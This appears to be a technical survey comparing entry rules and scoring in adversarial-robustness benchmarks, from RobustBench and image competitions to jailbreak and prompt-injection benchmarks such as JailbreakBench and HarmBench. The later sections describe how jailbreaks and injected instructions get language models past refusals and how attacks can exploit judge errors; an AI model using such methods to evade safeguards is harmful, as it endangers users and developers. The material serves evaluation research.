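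In RobustBench's April 2026 table for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, 16 of the 99 entries have a best known robust accuracy below their AutoAttack score.

| Evaluation that gave the lower figure | Entries | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' own tests with AutoAttack and MultiTargeted | 11 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| Authors' own tests with an adaptive version of AutoAttack (MixedNUTS) | 1 | 0.37 |
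| APGD with backward-pass approximation (MeanSparse) | 2 | 2.18 and 3.14 |
| AutoAttack plus adversarial examples made on the underlying model (Kang) | 1 | 7.08 |
| APGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack (k-Winners-Take-All) | 1 | 11.10 |

The large reductions all came from attacks chosen for the particular defence. Adding another general-purpose attack changed very little. However, the eleven models in the first row are conventional and gradients work well on them, so the comparison is partly between easy and difficult models.

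For the remaining 83 entries, both columns show the same number, either because nobody has tried a further attack or because further attacks have failed. A model that ten teams had attacked without success would deserve more confidence than one nobody had examined since it was listed, but readers can't tell the two apart. The maintainers could fix this by also recording unsuccessful attacks.

Outsiders sometimes test the leading models. RobustBench attributes the best known robust accuracy of its top CIFAR-100 entry to MALT, an attack that Melamed and others published in 2024. MALT lowered the figure from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000. This small drop is reassuring about the model, although another attack might lower the figure further.

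An attack must be run on the listed model itself to count. Tramèr and colleagues measured 0.16% for k-Winners-Take-All on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, but the listed model is a DenseNet-121, so the maintainers mention the 0.16% in a note and leave the score at 7.40%. This is correct for a table that ranks individual checkpoints, but the 0.16% is more informative for someone who wants to know whether the method works.

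The maintainers don't seem to have applied the lowest-figure rule everywhere. In late 2020, they listed a model from the paper "Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization" at its authors' figure of 52.81% and noted that AutoAttack had given 52.84%. By April 2026, both columns showed 52.84%, with no explanation. The difference is only about three images and doesn't affect the model's rank, but a dated list of changes for each entry would show whether the maintainers made a mistake or had a reason to reject the lower figure.

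### An invented submission from first listing to correction

Suppose a team submits a CIFAR-10 model to the leaderboard as it stood in April 2026. The team has run AutoAttack on 1,000 test images and measured a robust accuracy of 70.00%, but its employer hasn't yet approved the release of the weights. The ranks in the table show where the model would place among the 99 existing entries.

| State | What has happened | AutoAttack score | Best known figure | Rank |
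|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The team opens an issue and reports its result | 70.00%, from the team | None | Not listed |
| Unverified | The maintainers list the model without a checkpoint | 70.00%, from the team | 70.00% | 6th |
| Verified | The checkpoint arrives and the maintainers rerun AutoAttack on all 10,000 images | 69.40% | 69.40% | 7th |
| Flagged | The log of the rerun shows that Square Attack made a large difference | 69.40% | 69.40% | 7th |
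| Revised | An outsider submits a successful adaptive attack | 69.40% | 63.30% | 21st |
| Removed, if the checkpoint had never arrived | The maintainers delete the unverified entry | None | None | Not listed |

The drop from 70.00% to 69.40% is no reason for suspicion. With 1,000 images, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so the team could easily have tested a slightly easier sample. If the team had used all 10,000 images, a 0.6-point gap would be far too large to attribute to AutoAttack's randomness, and the maintainers would have to ask whether they had received the right checkpoint.

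The same rerun can verify and flag the model. In this case, the white-box attacks left 7,015 images and Square Attack broke another 75, which is 0.75 points and well above the threshold. The maintainers now know that the score really belongs to this checkpoint and also that it may be too high. The outsider then breaks 610 of the 6,940 images that had survived AutoAttack. (The maintainers use the word "unverified" but have no corresponding mark for an entry that they have checked.)

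If the team had never sent the weights, the outsider couldn't have attacked the model. The model would have stayed in sixth place, 15 places too high, until the maintainers removed it, which could have taken years without a deadline.

### How Kang 2021 and MeanSparse lost their leads

Both of these defences add something to a model that another team had already trained. Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, describe a component that can go on the final layer of any neural network. MeanSparse flattens small deviations inside the network. The underlying models are also on the leaderboards, so readers can see how much each addition seems to contribute.

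| Defence and dataset | Underlying model, best known | With the defence, AutoAttack | With the defence, best known | Apparent gain under AutoAttack | Difference after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang 2021, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% | +4.72 | −2.36 |
| MeanSparse on a Peng 2023 model, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% | +1.01 | −2.13 |
| MeanSparse on a Bartoldson 2024 model, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% | +1.57 | −0.61 |
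| MeanSparse on a Wang 2023 model, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% | +2.12 | −0.41 |

Under AutoAttack alone, all four defended models scored higher than the models they were based on, but under a more suitable attack, all four scored lower. On a leaderboard with only AutoAttack results, both methods would have looked like real progress.

The complete Kang model was tested on images altered by running APGD on its underlying model, whose gradients are reliable. Together with AutoAttack, these images reduced robust accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%, a drop of 708 images.

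Without the correction, the Kang model's 71.28% would have kept it in first place for more than two years, since no other model from before 2024 on the April 2026 list scores higher. It is now 16th. The maintainers must have corrected the score before they added MeanSparse, because a copy of the leaderboard on Nicholas Carlini's website has the 64.20% but no MeanSparse entries.

The MeanSparse revisions came from APGD with backward-pass approximation. The approximation let the attack also use the internal values that MeanSparse flattens and push them far enough from their averages to affect the model's answer.

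The leaderboard shows no reliability warning for either MeanSparse model on CIFAR-10, even though AutoAttack overestimated their robustness by at least 2.18 and 3.14 points. Enough gradient passes through the other values for the white-box attacks to partly work, so Square Attack presumably found few additional adversarial examples. Of the four CIFAR-10 entries whose scores fell by more than a point, AutoAttack flagged only k-Winners-Take-All and the Kang model.

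The revised figures show that the AutoAttack gains aren't evidence that either method helps. They don't prove that the additions made the models less robust, because all the scores are upper bounds and the underlying models may not have faced equally thorough attacks. The third row is the clearest example, because a gap of 0.61 points is only 61 images and a better attack on the Bartoldson model might close it.

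The leaderboard lists the attack behind each of these revisions but not the person who ran it. When a lower figure comes from the paper's authors, there is usually a note that it is from the original evaluation. The Kang and MeanSparse entries have no such note, so outsiders or the maintainers probably found these results. Naming the contributor would give researchers some credit for work they can rarely publish by itself. A link to the attack code would be even more useful, because others could try the attack on similar defences.

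### The maintainers' preprocessing error

Maintainers also have to correct their own mistakes. The ImageNet leaderboard for common corruptions uses ImageNet-C, a set of damaged photographs. In May 2022, Croce and colleagues announced that they had been preparing these images incorrectly. After they fixed the problem, the top two models swapped places.

The evaluation code enlarged every image to 256 × 256 pixels and then cut out the central 224 × 224. This is common for ImageNet photographs, but the ImageNet-C images already measured 224 × 224. The crop therefore kept only the central 87.5% of each image's width and height, or about 77% of its area, and the enlargement slightly changed the texture of the corruptions. All the models were tested on these altered images, but the effect on their scores evidently differed.

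The same mistake affected every test image, so testing more of them would not have helped. The benchmark applies 15 types of corruption at 5 levels of severity to 5,000 photographs, which gives 375,000 test images per model and makes random sampling error very small. Someone had to compare the code with the format of the images to find the mistake, because rerunning the same code would not have revealed it.

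The procedure for external evaluations couldn't have corrected this error either, because it can only lower a score. A preprocessing mistake can make a score too low as well as too high, so maintainers need to be able to replace a result. They should check outside attacks just as carefully, because if someone submits altered images that slightly exceed the limit and the maintainers miss this, the lowest-figure rule will keep the invalid result on the leaderboard until somebody checks it again.

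Croce and colleagues announced the correction in the README and linked to the GitHub issue, but the announcement doesn't name the two models or give their old scores. Anyone who had cited the earlier ranking would have to work out whether their claim was still true. The maintainers could recalculate the scores because they had the models. An unverified entry would have kept whatever score its authors had sent, and nobody could have known whether they had also cropped the images.

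## Entry rules in contests, claim registers and unrestricted benchmarks

RobustBench tests every model with the same attack, so it has to exclude defences on which that attack is unreliable. Organisers of other robustness tests have tried to avoid such exclusions by letting competitors attack each other's models, asking volunteers to test published claims, or running a collection of attacks on whatever defences they chose.

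### Competitions that ran submitted code

Google Brain organised a competition for the 2017 NIPS (now NeurIPS) machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow et al., 2018) argues that researchers can't settle whether a defence works by testing it themselves, even with many attacks, because a new attack may work in a way they didn't anticipate. The organisers therefore invited teams to submit both attacks and defences, and ran every attack against every defence.

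Participants submitted programs, and the organisers ran them in isolation on 100 cloud machines. Each program had 500 seconds to process 100 images, and a defence got no credit for images it didn't finish. The organisers collected 5,000 new photographs for the final and kept them secret, so nobody could tune a model to the test set. The ℓ∞ limit on changes to an image varied between batches, from 4/255 to 16/255. The organisers moved every altered image back inside the limit before passing it to the defences, so attackers couldn't gain anything by exceeding it.

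The rules didn't exclude any kind of defence, but the threat model favoured some. Attackers could neither inspect nor query the defences, so they had to make images that would fool classifiers in general. Kurakin and colleagues note that defences which clean the image before classifying it can work well if the attacker is unaware of them, but are known to fail otherwise. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the winning defence, which was of this kind. The designers trained networks to remove the alterations made by 14 kinds of attack, and averaged the outputs of four classifiers.

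The final round had 107 defences and 156 attacks. The organisers ranked defences by their average accuracy over all the attacks that ran without failures. After the competition, they calculated each defence's lowest accuracy against any single attack.

| Rank | Team | Average accuracy over all attacks | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
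| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

Ranking the first four teams by the last column would reverse their order, and the defence with the best worst-case result came 24th. A successful attack barely lowers the average when most of the other attacks are weak. The published scores imply that 145 attacks counted. If a defence kept 96% accuracy against 144 of them and 12% against the other one, its average would still be 95.4%.

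Even the last column overestimates robust accuracy, because it uses one attack for all the images, whereas a real attacker could choose the best attack for each image.

Running every attack against every defence also takes a lot of computation. With 107 defences, 156 attacks and 5,000 photographs, the final required up to 83 million classifications. Doubling the number of teams on both sides would quadruple the work. On RobustBench, the work grows only with the number of models, which makes it easier to keep a leaderboard open indefinitely.

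The 2018 competition gave attackers more information. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, by Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, explains that attackers could submit images to a defence and see its final decision, but not its class scores or gradients. Participants submitted code repositories. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Robust Model Track* says the organisers tested each defence against the five best attacks, a selection they updated every two weeks. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* gives the same schedule for attackers, who faced the five best defences. Each side could therefore respond to the other's progress until the final submission date, provisionally 1 November 2018.

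The scoring also changed, and according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which describes the winning method, the organisers scored each defence by the smallest change that made it fail. A weak attack can't improve a defence's score, because only the smallest successful change counts. The average change needed to make the winner fail was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up, in a field of about 2,000 submissions.

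*Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the attack that came second in the targeted-attack track, reports that more than 60 teams took part. It also reports, from private correspondence, that most of the winning models used a form of adversarial training and that denoisers were "notably absent". This fits the idea that the 2017 winner benefited from attackers who couldn't probe it. But the two competitions also differed in their images and scoring, so the comparison is only suggestive.

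Croce and colleagues object that competitions with a deadline can identify only the best defences available at the time. Defences developed after the deadline cannot be entered, and nobody has to update the results when a better attack appears.

### One fixed model with secret weights

In 2017, Aleksander Madry's group at MIT published two challenges to attack its own adversarially trained models, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, rather than collecting defences as was usual. According to the *CIFAR10 Challenge*, the group released the training code and network architecture but kept the weights secret. Attackers could train a similar model and hope that images that fooled it would also fool the original. The group ranked attacks by how far they reduced the model's accuracy.

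According to the *MNIST Challenge*, the group promised from the start to publish the secret weights after about two months, extended the MNIST deadline once, and released the MNIST model on 19 October 2017. It released the CIFAR-10 weights on 10 December. The group then stopped accepting black-box entries and opened leaderboards for white-box attacks. RobustBench, by contrast, sets no release date for the weights it receives privately.

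The black-box attacks lowered the MNIST model's accuracy only slightly. One of the listed attacks, AdvGAN, left it at 92.76%, according to a copy of the challenge page on Ecosyste.ms. The white-box stage was harder, but the 46% accuracy the group claimed for CIFAR-10 was only about 2 points above AutoAttack's later result.

The format gives attackers a stable target and makes their results easy to compare, but it can't rank defences because it has only one defence per dataset. Madry's group hoped that inventors of other defences would issue similar challenges, but each inventor would have had to run a separate leaderboard and attract attackers to it. The MNIST challenge closed to submissions on 3 May 2022.

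### The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest

Brown and colleagues designed a contest with no end date and no limit on how much attackers could change an image. A model had to label each picture "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain, and a single confident mistake on an unambiguous picture would break it. Brown and Olsson (2018) explain in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that attackers could take new photographs, use 3D software or generate pictures with another model. At least three people would then have to agree on what each picture showed.

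A defence had to meet four conditions to enter:

- It had to classify 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures without error, and could abstain on the rest. This stopped developers from submitting a model that always abstains.
- It had to withstand every adversarial image that attackers had submitted so far.
- It had to run in a standard software container and process at least one image per minute on a specified graphics processor.
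- Its code had to be readable and written in TensorFlow, PyTorch, Caffe or plain NumPy. A review board could reject defences that were obfuscated or exceptionally hard to reproduce.

The contest would give attackers the trained model and the code for training and running it, whereas RobustBench doesn't require training code and accepts private weights. In return for this fuller disclosure, the contest admitted all three kinds of defence that RobustBench excludes, because people would study each one and design attacks for it. The contest banned only obfuscated code, so a defence with useless gradients could enter if attackers could tell from the code how it worked.

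Some of these conditions would have been weak filters. The organisers planned to publish all attack images every week, so a developer could train on them and meet the second condition without making the model more robust to new images. The speed limit also allowed very slow defences. At one image per minute, the 5,000 queries that Square Attack makes for a single image would take about three and a half days. Attackers with several processors could shorten this, but a slow defence might survive partly because attacking it took so long.

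An eligible defence would start out "unstaked": the organisers would publish it but offer no money for breaking it. A "staked" defence carried a small prize for the first team to break it, and if it survived for 90 days, its designers would win half of the prize pool. The organisers couldn't afford to stake every entry, so the review board would choose the most promising ones every few weeks. It would look for defences that were easy to run and had some chance of winning, and would prefer peer-reviewed work. It could stake a prominent defence even if it was hard to run.

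A team that the board passed over could put up the stake itself. An attacker who broke the defence would get the money, and if nobody did, the team would get it back along with its share of the prize. This gave designers a reason to test their own work honestly first, because overconfidence would cost them money, but it also favoured teams with money to risk.

The proposal had unusually detailed rules for disputes. Defenders could appeal if they thought a picture was ambiguous. Board members couldn't win prizes, and had to withdraw from decisions about recent co-authors or colleagues. Before paying the main prize, the board would re-examine every picture the human judges had rejected, in case one was a valid attack. RobustBench needs such rules less, because a computer can check whether a change to a picture is within a numerical limit.

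The contest would have required considerable labour. Each established team could submit 10 attack images a day, so 20 active teams could have generated 200 images and at least 600 human judgements every day. The contest could have found a winner, but it couldn't have ranked the losing models, because a model that failed on one picture in a million would have counted as broken, just like one that failed on half of them.

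### How far the contest got

Brown and colleagues first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, and said they would launch the contest with prizes once somebody had clearly beaten them. The warm-up couldn't establish real robustness, because even a worthless four-line defence could stop two of the attacks. The leaderboard in the project's repository shows rapid progress, measured as accuracy on the 80% of images about which the model was most confident.

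| Model | Date | Rotations and shifts | Small ℓ∞ changes (SPSA attack) | Small ℓ2 changes (Boundary attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain's undefended ResNet, trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | December 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The January 2019 entry wasn't open source, so the warm-up did not enforce the openness that the full contest would have required. Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato published the code for their December 2019 entry.

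In a status note, Brown and colleagues wrote that they were verifying Qin and Uesato's claim and preparing to launch the full contest. A copy of the page on Ecosyste.ms dates the note to April 2020. The repository last changed on 17 September 2020, according to a software index updated in December 2025. Its leaderboard contains only warm-up results, so the full contest probably never began. The review board, stakes and 90-day test were carefully designed, but there are no results to judge them by.

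A later competition also dropped the limit on changes but focused on attacks. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) argues, much as Brown and Olsson had, that real attackers needn't keep their changes small. It defines the goal as making large, visible changes that fool a model but not a person.

### RobustML's register of claims

RobustML collects published claims about defences for other researchers to test. Its aim, according to the documentation for the robustml package, is to make it easy to state "specific, testable claims". To be listed, a white-box defence needs public code and a claim that names the dataset, the threat model and the accuracy under attack. The register lists published and unpublished defences separately. Anyone can propose a defence or an analysis through the project's repository, robust-ml's *Adversarial Example Defenses*.

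The RobustML package provides a common format for defences and attacks, so an attacker can load a model and test its stated claim directly. Because this is the test the defence's designers had in mind, nobody can dismiss a successful attack by saying that the defence was meant for something else. RobustBench solves the same problem by imposing its own threat models.

However, the claims are hard to compare. RobustML's list of published defences includes claims for ℓ∞ limits of 4/255, 8/255 and 10/255 on various datasets. Some give accuracy on all images, as is usual, while others count only images that the underlying model originally classified correctly. The claim for Pixel Deflection, for example, is 81% accuracy on correctly classified images. If the underlying model were right on 75% of all images, that would be about 61% accuracy on all images. For another defence, the claim is an attack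 success rate of only 0.45%, with no accuracy given.

A precise claim can also fail to identify the model it describes. RobustML lists PixelDefend's claim for CIFAR-10 as 70%, but Athalye and colleagues compared their attack with a claim of 46% for the same dataset. The original paper probably tested the method with more than one classifier. Attaching a checkpoint to each claim would remove this uncertainty.

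RobustML lists defences without running its own attacks on them. Its published list still includes thermometer encoding with a claimed accuracy of 79%, although Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30% in 2018. If nobody else has analysed a defence, readers see only its designers' number. Croce and colleagues call RobustML a valuable contribution, but found that the community didn't submit evaluations often enough for it to give an overview of recent work. In a copy of the list from December 2025, the newest venue is NeurIPS 2019. RobustBench also depends on volunteers for adaptive attacks, but every model has at least an AutoAttack score.

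### Benchmarks without eligibility restrictions

A research team can also select defences from the literature and run many attacks on them itself. DEEPSEC, presented at a leading security conference in 2019, tested many combinations of attacks and defences this way. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, concluded that DEEPSEC's results were "fundamentally flawed and misleading".

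According to Carlini, DEEPSEC generated adversarial examples on undefended models and then tested the defences on them, so the attacks took no account of what each defence did. Attackers in the 2017 competition couldn't see the defences either, but they knew they would face some and could prepare. Carlini also found errors in DEEPSEC's implementations of attacks and defences that made them look much less effective than they were. Using the defences' original code and checkpoints would have avoided the errors in the defences.

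DEEPSEC also averaged the results of different attacks. If three attacks leave a model with 90%, 90% and 0% accuracy, the average is 60%, but an attacker would use the third, so the model's robust accuracy is zero. Adding more weak attacks would raise the average further. Carlini also objected that the developers had made statistical errors and hadn't reported how much their results varied. None of these faults comes from accepting too many kinds of defence, so eligibility restrictions alone wouldn't have fixed them.

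In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) replaced single scores with curves to give a fuller picture. Some of the curves show how accuracy falls as the allowed change grows. Suppose that model A keeps 60% accuracy at a limit of 4/255 and 30% at 8/255, while model B keeps 50% and 40%. The curves would show that A is more accurate at the smaller limit and B at the larger, whereas a table for one limit would show only one of these results. The team used 15 attacks and wrote much of the software itself because each existing library had fewer than 10 of them, according to the supplement to the 2020 conference version.

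Croce and colleagues criticise this benchmark for testing only five defences on CIFAR-10, leaving out some of the strongest defences and attacks, and placing no restrictions on the models it accepts. In a few cases, it measured higher robustness than the original papers had reported. For the same model and threat model, this can only mean that the benchmark's attacks were weaker than those the defence's designers had used. Maintainers can check their own test by comparing its results with the published figures, and should investigate any result that is higher.

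Scores on a leaderboard for RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted class, also tended to be higher than those in the original papers, even though Croce and colleagues describe RayS as a leading attack of its type. RayS can run on models without useful gradients, so it needs fewer restrictions than AutoAttack, but it measures ordinary models less accurately.

ARES-Bench, a later benchmark from the same line of work as Dong and colleagues', keeps the curves but broadens the range of tests. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) points out that earlier benchmarks rarely examined adversarial examples together with natural changes in the images, and covers both. This gives a better idea of a model's general behavior, but it doesn't make the result for any one attack more reliable.

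The table compares the designs by what they required and who checked it.

| Design | Required for entry | Who checked | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 competition | A program that runs within the time limit | Organisers, using rival teams' attacks | 1 October 2017 | 107 defences; the winner's accuracy fell to 11.8% against one attack |
| NeurIPS 2018 competition | A code repository with a working model | Organisers, using the five best attacks | 1 November 2018 (provisional) | About 2,000 submissions; adversarial training did well |
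| MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges | An attack on the group's own model | Madry's group | Late 2017 for black-box attacks | Both models released; MNIST closed in 2022 |
| Unrestricted Adversarial Examples contest | Readable code, public weights and survival of earlier attacks | Attackers, human judges and a review board | None; 90 days unbroken to win | Warm-up only; no sign that the full contest began |
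| RobustML | Public code and a precise claim | Volunteers | None | Too few evaluations; newest published entry from 2019 |
| DEEPSEC | No submissions; developers chose the defences | Its developers | None | Carlini found its conclusions invalid |
| Dong and colleagues' benchmark | No submissions; researchers chose the defences | The same researchers | None | Some scores were higher than the original papers' |

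## Entry rules for jailbreak and prompt-injection benchmarks

A jailbreak is a prompt, usually from the user, that gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an e-mail, web page or other material that the model reads while working for a user, and the model follows them. The victim is the user, whose assistant might forward private data or delete files.

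The maintainer of a jailbreak or prompt-injection benchmark has to decide which defences to accept and on what evidence. RobustBench's entry rules depend on a numerical limit on the attacker, a stored label for every image and a file of model weights. A maintainer who tests language models may have none of these.

### What changes for a maintainer

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, point out that someone who attacks an image classifier makes a small change to an existing picture, whereas someone who attacks a language model may write any text at all. Maintainers therefore can't define the test by a limit such as 8/255. They fix a list of harmful requests, or "behaviours", and measure how often attackers get the model to carry them out:

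attack success rate = (1/N) × (number of the N attack prompts for which a judge decides that the model did what the attacker wanted)

A low attack success rate is good for the defence, but the measured rate is only a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve, for the same reason that measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

People can't read every response, so the judge is usually another language model, which makes mistakes. Image benchmarks avoid this problem by comparing the tested model's answer with the correct class.

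Language models also normally choose each word partly at random. If a model refuses a harmful request 98% of the time, a single test will probably show a refusal, but an attacker who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Mazeika and colleagues remove this randomness by making the model always choose the most likely next word, as does *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024). Repeated tests then give nearly the same text, but the score leaves out harmful answers that would otherwise appear once in 50 tries.

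Many widely used models run only on their owners' servers, so the benchmark maintainer has no checkpoint to store. The owner can also change the model or the filters around it without telling anyone.

Finally, a language model that refuses every request is useless but gets a perfect attack success rate of zero, so maintainers need a separate test with harmless requests. By contrast, an image classifier that always answers "cat" has a low robust accuracy because most of its answers are wrong.

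### JailbreakBench's open admission policy

JailbreakBench shares five of its twelve authors with RobustBench, and its leaderboard website reuses RobustBench's code. It accepts any jailbreak attack and any defence, including test-time defences that wrap extra steps around a model, whereas RobustBench excludes defences with zero gradients, randomness or an optimisation loop. Chao and colleagues say that the field is too young for restrictions and that they may add rules as it matures.

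The benchmark standardises nearly everything except the attack. It has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories, fixed system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), a fixed judge and a fixed response length of 150 tokens (word fragments). It also has 100 harmless requests on the same topics. For example, one harmful behaviour is providing a business model for a fake charity, and its harmless counterpart is describing businesses that misused donations.

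The main entry requirement is the attack prompts themselves, which JailbreakBench describes on its website as "explicitly required for submissions". According to a copy of the project's README in Ecosyste.ms' *jailbreakbench*, submitters provide one prompt for each behaviour on each of two open-weight models, Vicuna and Llama-2, or 200 in total. They may leave gaps where the attack failed and add prompts for two date-stamped versions of OpenAI's GPT models. The archive stores each prompt with the model's response, the judge's decision and the number of queries. Anyone can rerun a prompt on the same open-weight model to check whether it still works, just as RobustBench's maintainers can rerun a model on an altered image.

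A defence enters by a different route:

1. The designer writes the defence as code in the project's common format and records its settings.
2. The designer submits the code as a pull request, a proposed change to the project's repository.
3. After the maintainers have merged the code, the designer runs attack prompts against the defence and submits the results.

The maintainers get working code, which RobustBench doesn't require from everyone. A new model must also be publicly available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, whereas RobustBench allows private checkpoints. But the procedure sets no minimum strength for the attack. A defence's designer can submit prompts that someone else wrote for an undefended model, and such a weak test makes the defence look stronger than it is.

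For their baseline results, Chao and colleagues took the prompts from their most successful attack, which they had prepared against undefended models, and tried them on the same models with five simple defences added.

| Defence | Success on Vicuna | Success on Llama-2 | Success on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 90% | 78% |
| SmoothLLM (runs the model on ten randomly altered copies of the prompt) | 68% | 0% | 56% |
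| Filter for improbable text | 88% | 73% | 70% |
| Erase-and-Check (deletes parts of the prompt and checks the rest) | 24% | 25% | 10% |
| Replacing 5% of words with synonyms | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Removing words that aren't in a dictionary | 91% | 0% | 46% |

Swapping one word in twenty for a synonym looks like the best defence in the table, and Chao and colleagues call it surprisingly effective. But the result may only mean that the stored prompts stop working when a few words change. An attacker who knew about the substitution could look for prompts that survive it. Chao and colleagues stress that their test is possibly the simplest kind and isn't adaptive, and that a proper evaluation needs attacks designed for each defence. RobustBench's determinism rule would exclude both SmoothLLM and synonym substitution.

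RobustBench's restrictions make sense because AutoAttack works reasonably well on the models that remain. Chao and colleagues had good reason to keep JailbreakBench open, because they had no comparable standard attack and expected each defence to need a different one. Restrictions would have reduced the number of entries without making the remaining scores reliable. Under this policy, however, a low attack success rate on JailbreakBench may reflect a strong defence or a lack of serious attempts to break it.

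Nobody may use the benchmark's judge while developing an attack or defence, although the README's example attack settings list "jailbreakbench" as the judge, which seems to contradict this rule. The maintainers may read the submitted responses and flag an entry if the judge has wrongly counted many of them as harmful. They also flag defences that refuse more than 90% of the harmless requests. This threshold is very generous. Without any added defence, Vicuna refuses 9% of these requests and Llama-2 more than 60%.

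### HarmBench's split between development and test

HarmBench came out in February 2024 with results for 18 attack methods and 33 language models. It has 510 behaviours, 110 of which include an image. Mazeika and colleagues reserve 410 for the final test and 100 for development. Nobody may tune an attack or defence on the test behaviours, or on requests that mean the same thing.

Mazeika and colleagues apply the same idea to the judge, because several earlier attacks had used one judge both to search for prompts and to score the results. They provide a development judge trained from a different base model on half the data. It made 51 errors on their labelled responses and the test judge made 41, but only 26 were the same. An attack that exploits the development judge's mistakes will therefore often fail against the test judge.

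These rules work only if researchers follow them, because the test behaviours are public. A copy of HarmBench's README on Ecosyste.ms explains how users can add a model to their own installation and run the evaluation, but it does not describe how to submit a score to the maintainers. HarmBench is therefore closer to a shared test that researchers run themselves than to a leaderboard with controlled entry.

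The team did make one choice that resembles RobustBench's restrictions. It limited its large comparison to model-level defences, which change the model itself, for example through safety training, and left out system-level defences such as input or output filters. It argues that each filter needs its own adaptive attack, whereas an existing set of attacks can test a trained model's robustness more easily. Users can still test system-level defences with the software.

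| Question | RobustBench | JailbreakBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which defences qualify? | Deterministic models with useful gradients and no optimisation loop | Any | Any in the software; only model-level ones in the published comparison |
| Who chooses the attack? | Maintainers, who use AutoAttack | Submitters | Maintainers, who provide 18 methods |
| What does a designer hand over? | Paper and checkpoint | Defence code and attack prompts, or a public model | Nothing; users run the test themselves |
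| What guards against tailoring to the test? | Outside attacks | Ban on using the judge during development | Separate behaviours and judges for development and testing |

A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks favours defences trained against one of those attacks. Mazeika and colleagues propose a defence called R2D2, which trains a model against an attack called GCG. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time on the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% on two Llama-2 models. The improvement was smaller for attacks that don't resemble GCG, and the average success rate across all attacks was lower on both Llama-2 models than on the R2D2 model.

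The comparison ranks models by this average, which can hide a serious weakness, as the 2017 competition's scoring could. All 33 models were vulnerable to at least one attack.

### Disagreement between judges

Chao and colleagues tested six judges on 300 prompt-response pairs. Three experts had labelled the attack examples, and they agreed with one another about 95% of the time.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference labels | Harmless responses counted as harmful | Harmful responses missed |
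|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of fixed phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Suppose an attack succeeds on half of all requests. If each judge made mistakes at the rates in the table, phrase matching would give an attack success rate of about 78%, Llama-3-70B 53% and Llama Guard 24%, even though the model and the attack were the same. A leaderboard therefore can't meaningfully compare scores from different judges.

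Maintainers can't simply correct for these rates, because the judge's errors depend on the kind of response. If Llama-3-70B marked 11.6% of harmless responses as harmful whatever their kind, it would almost never find zero successes among 100 requests. Yet Chao and colleagues report 0% success rates for several combinations of attack and model. The judge presumably rarely misclassifies plain refusals and makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous answers.

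GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B made nearly the same number of errors as judges (29 and 28). Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B because its weights are public, while GPT-4 is expensive to query and its owner can change it. Mazeika and colleagues also avoid closed judges because these models may change without warning or disappear within a year.

A judge's measured accuracy also depends on who built the test set. On Mazeika and colleagues' own labelled responses, HarmBench's judge agreed with people 93.2% of the time and GPT-4 88.4%. On Chao and colleagues' set, GPT-4 was ahead by 12 points. That set includes 100 harmless examples that superficially resemble harmful ones, and HarmBench's judge wrongly flagged many of them. The two projects also define success differently. Mazeika and colleagues count a model's clear attempt even if, say, its code contains errors, because they want to separate willingness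 from ability. Chao and colleagues' judge checks for specific harmful details that address the request.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens the model generates could change the success rate by up to 30% under the phrase-matching methods of earlier papers. They fixed it at 512 in HarmBench, more than three times JailbreakBench's 150, so success rates from the two benchmarks shouldn't appear side by side.

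Judge errors matter more when an attacker can search for them. If a judge wrongly accepts 11.6% of harmless responses and an attack tries 30 prompts until the judge accepts a response, the chance of at least one false success is about 97%, assuming the errors are independent. Both projects therefore forbid developers from using the final judge, and maintainers also have good reason to read a sample of the responses judged successful.

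### Drift of hosted models

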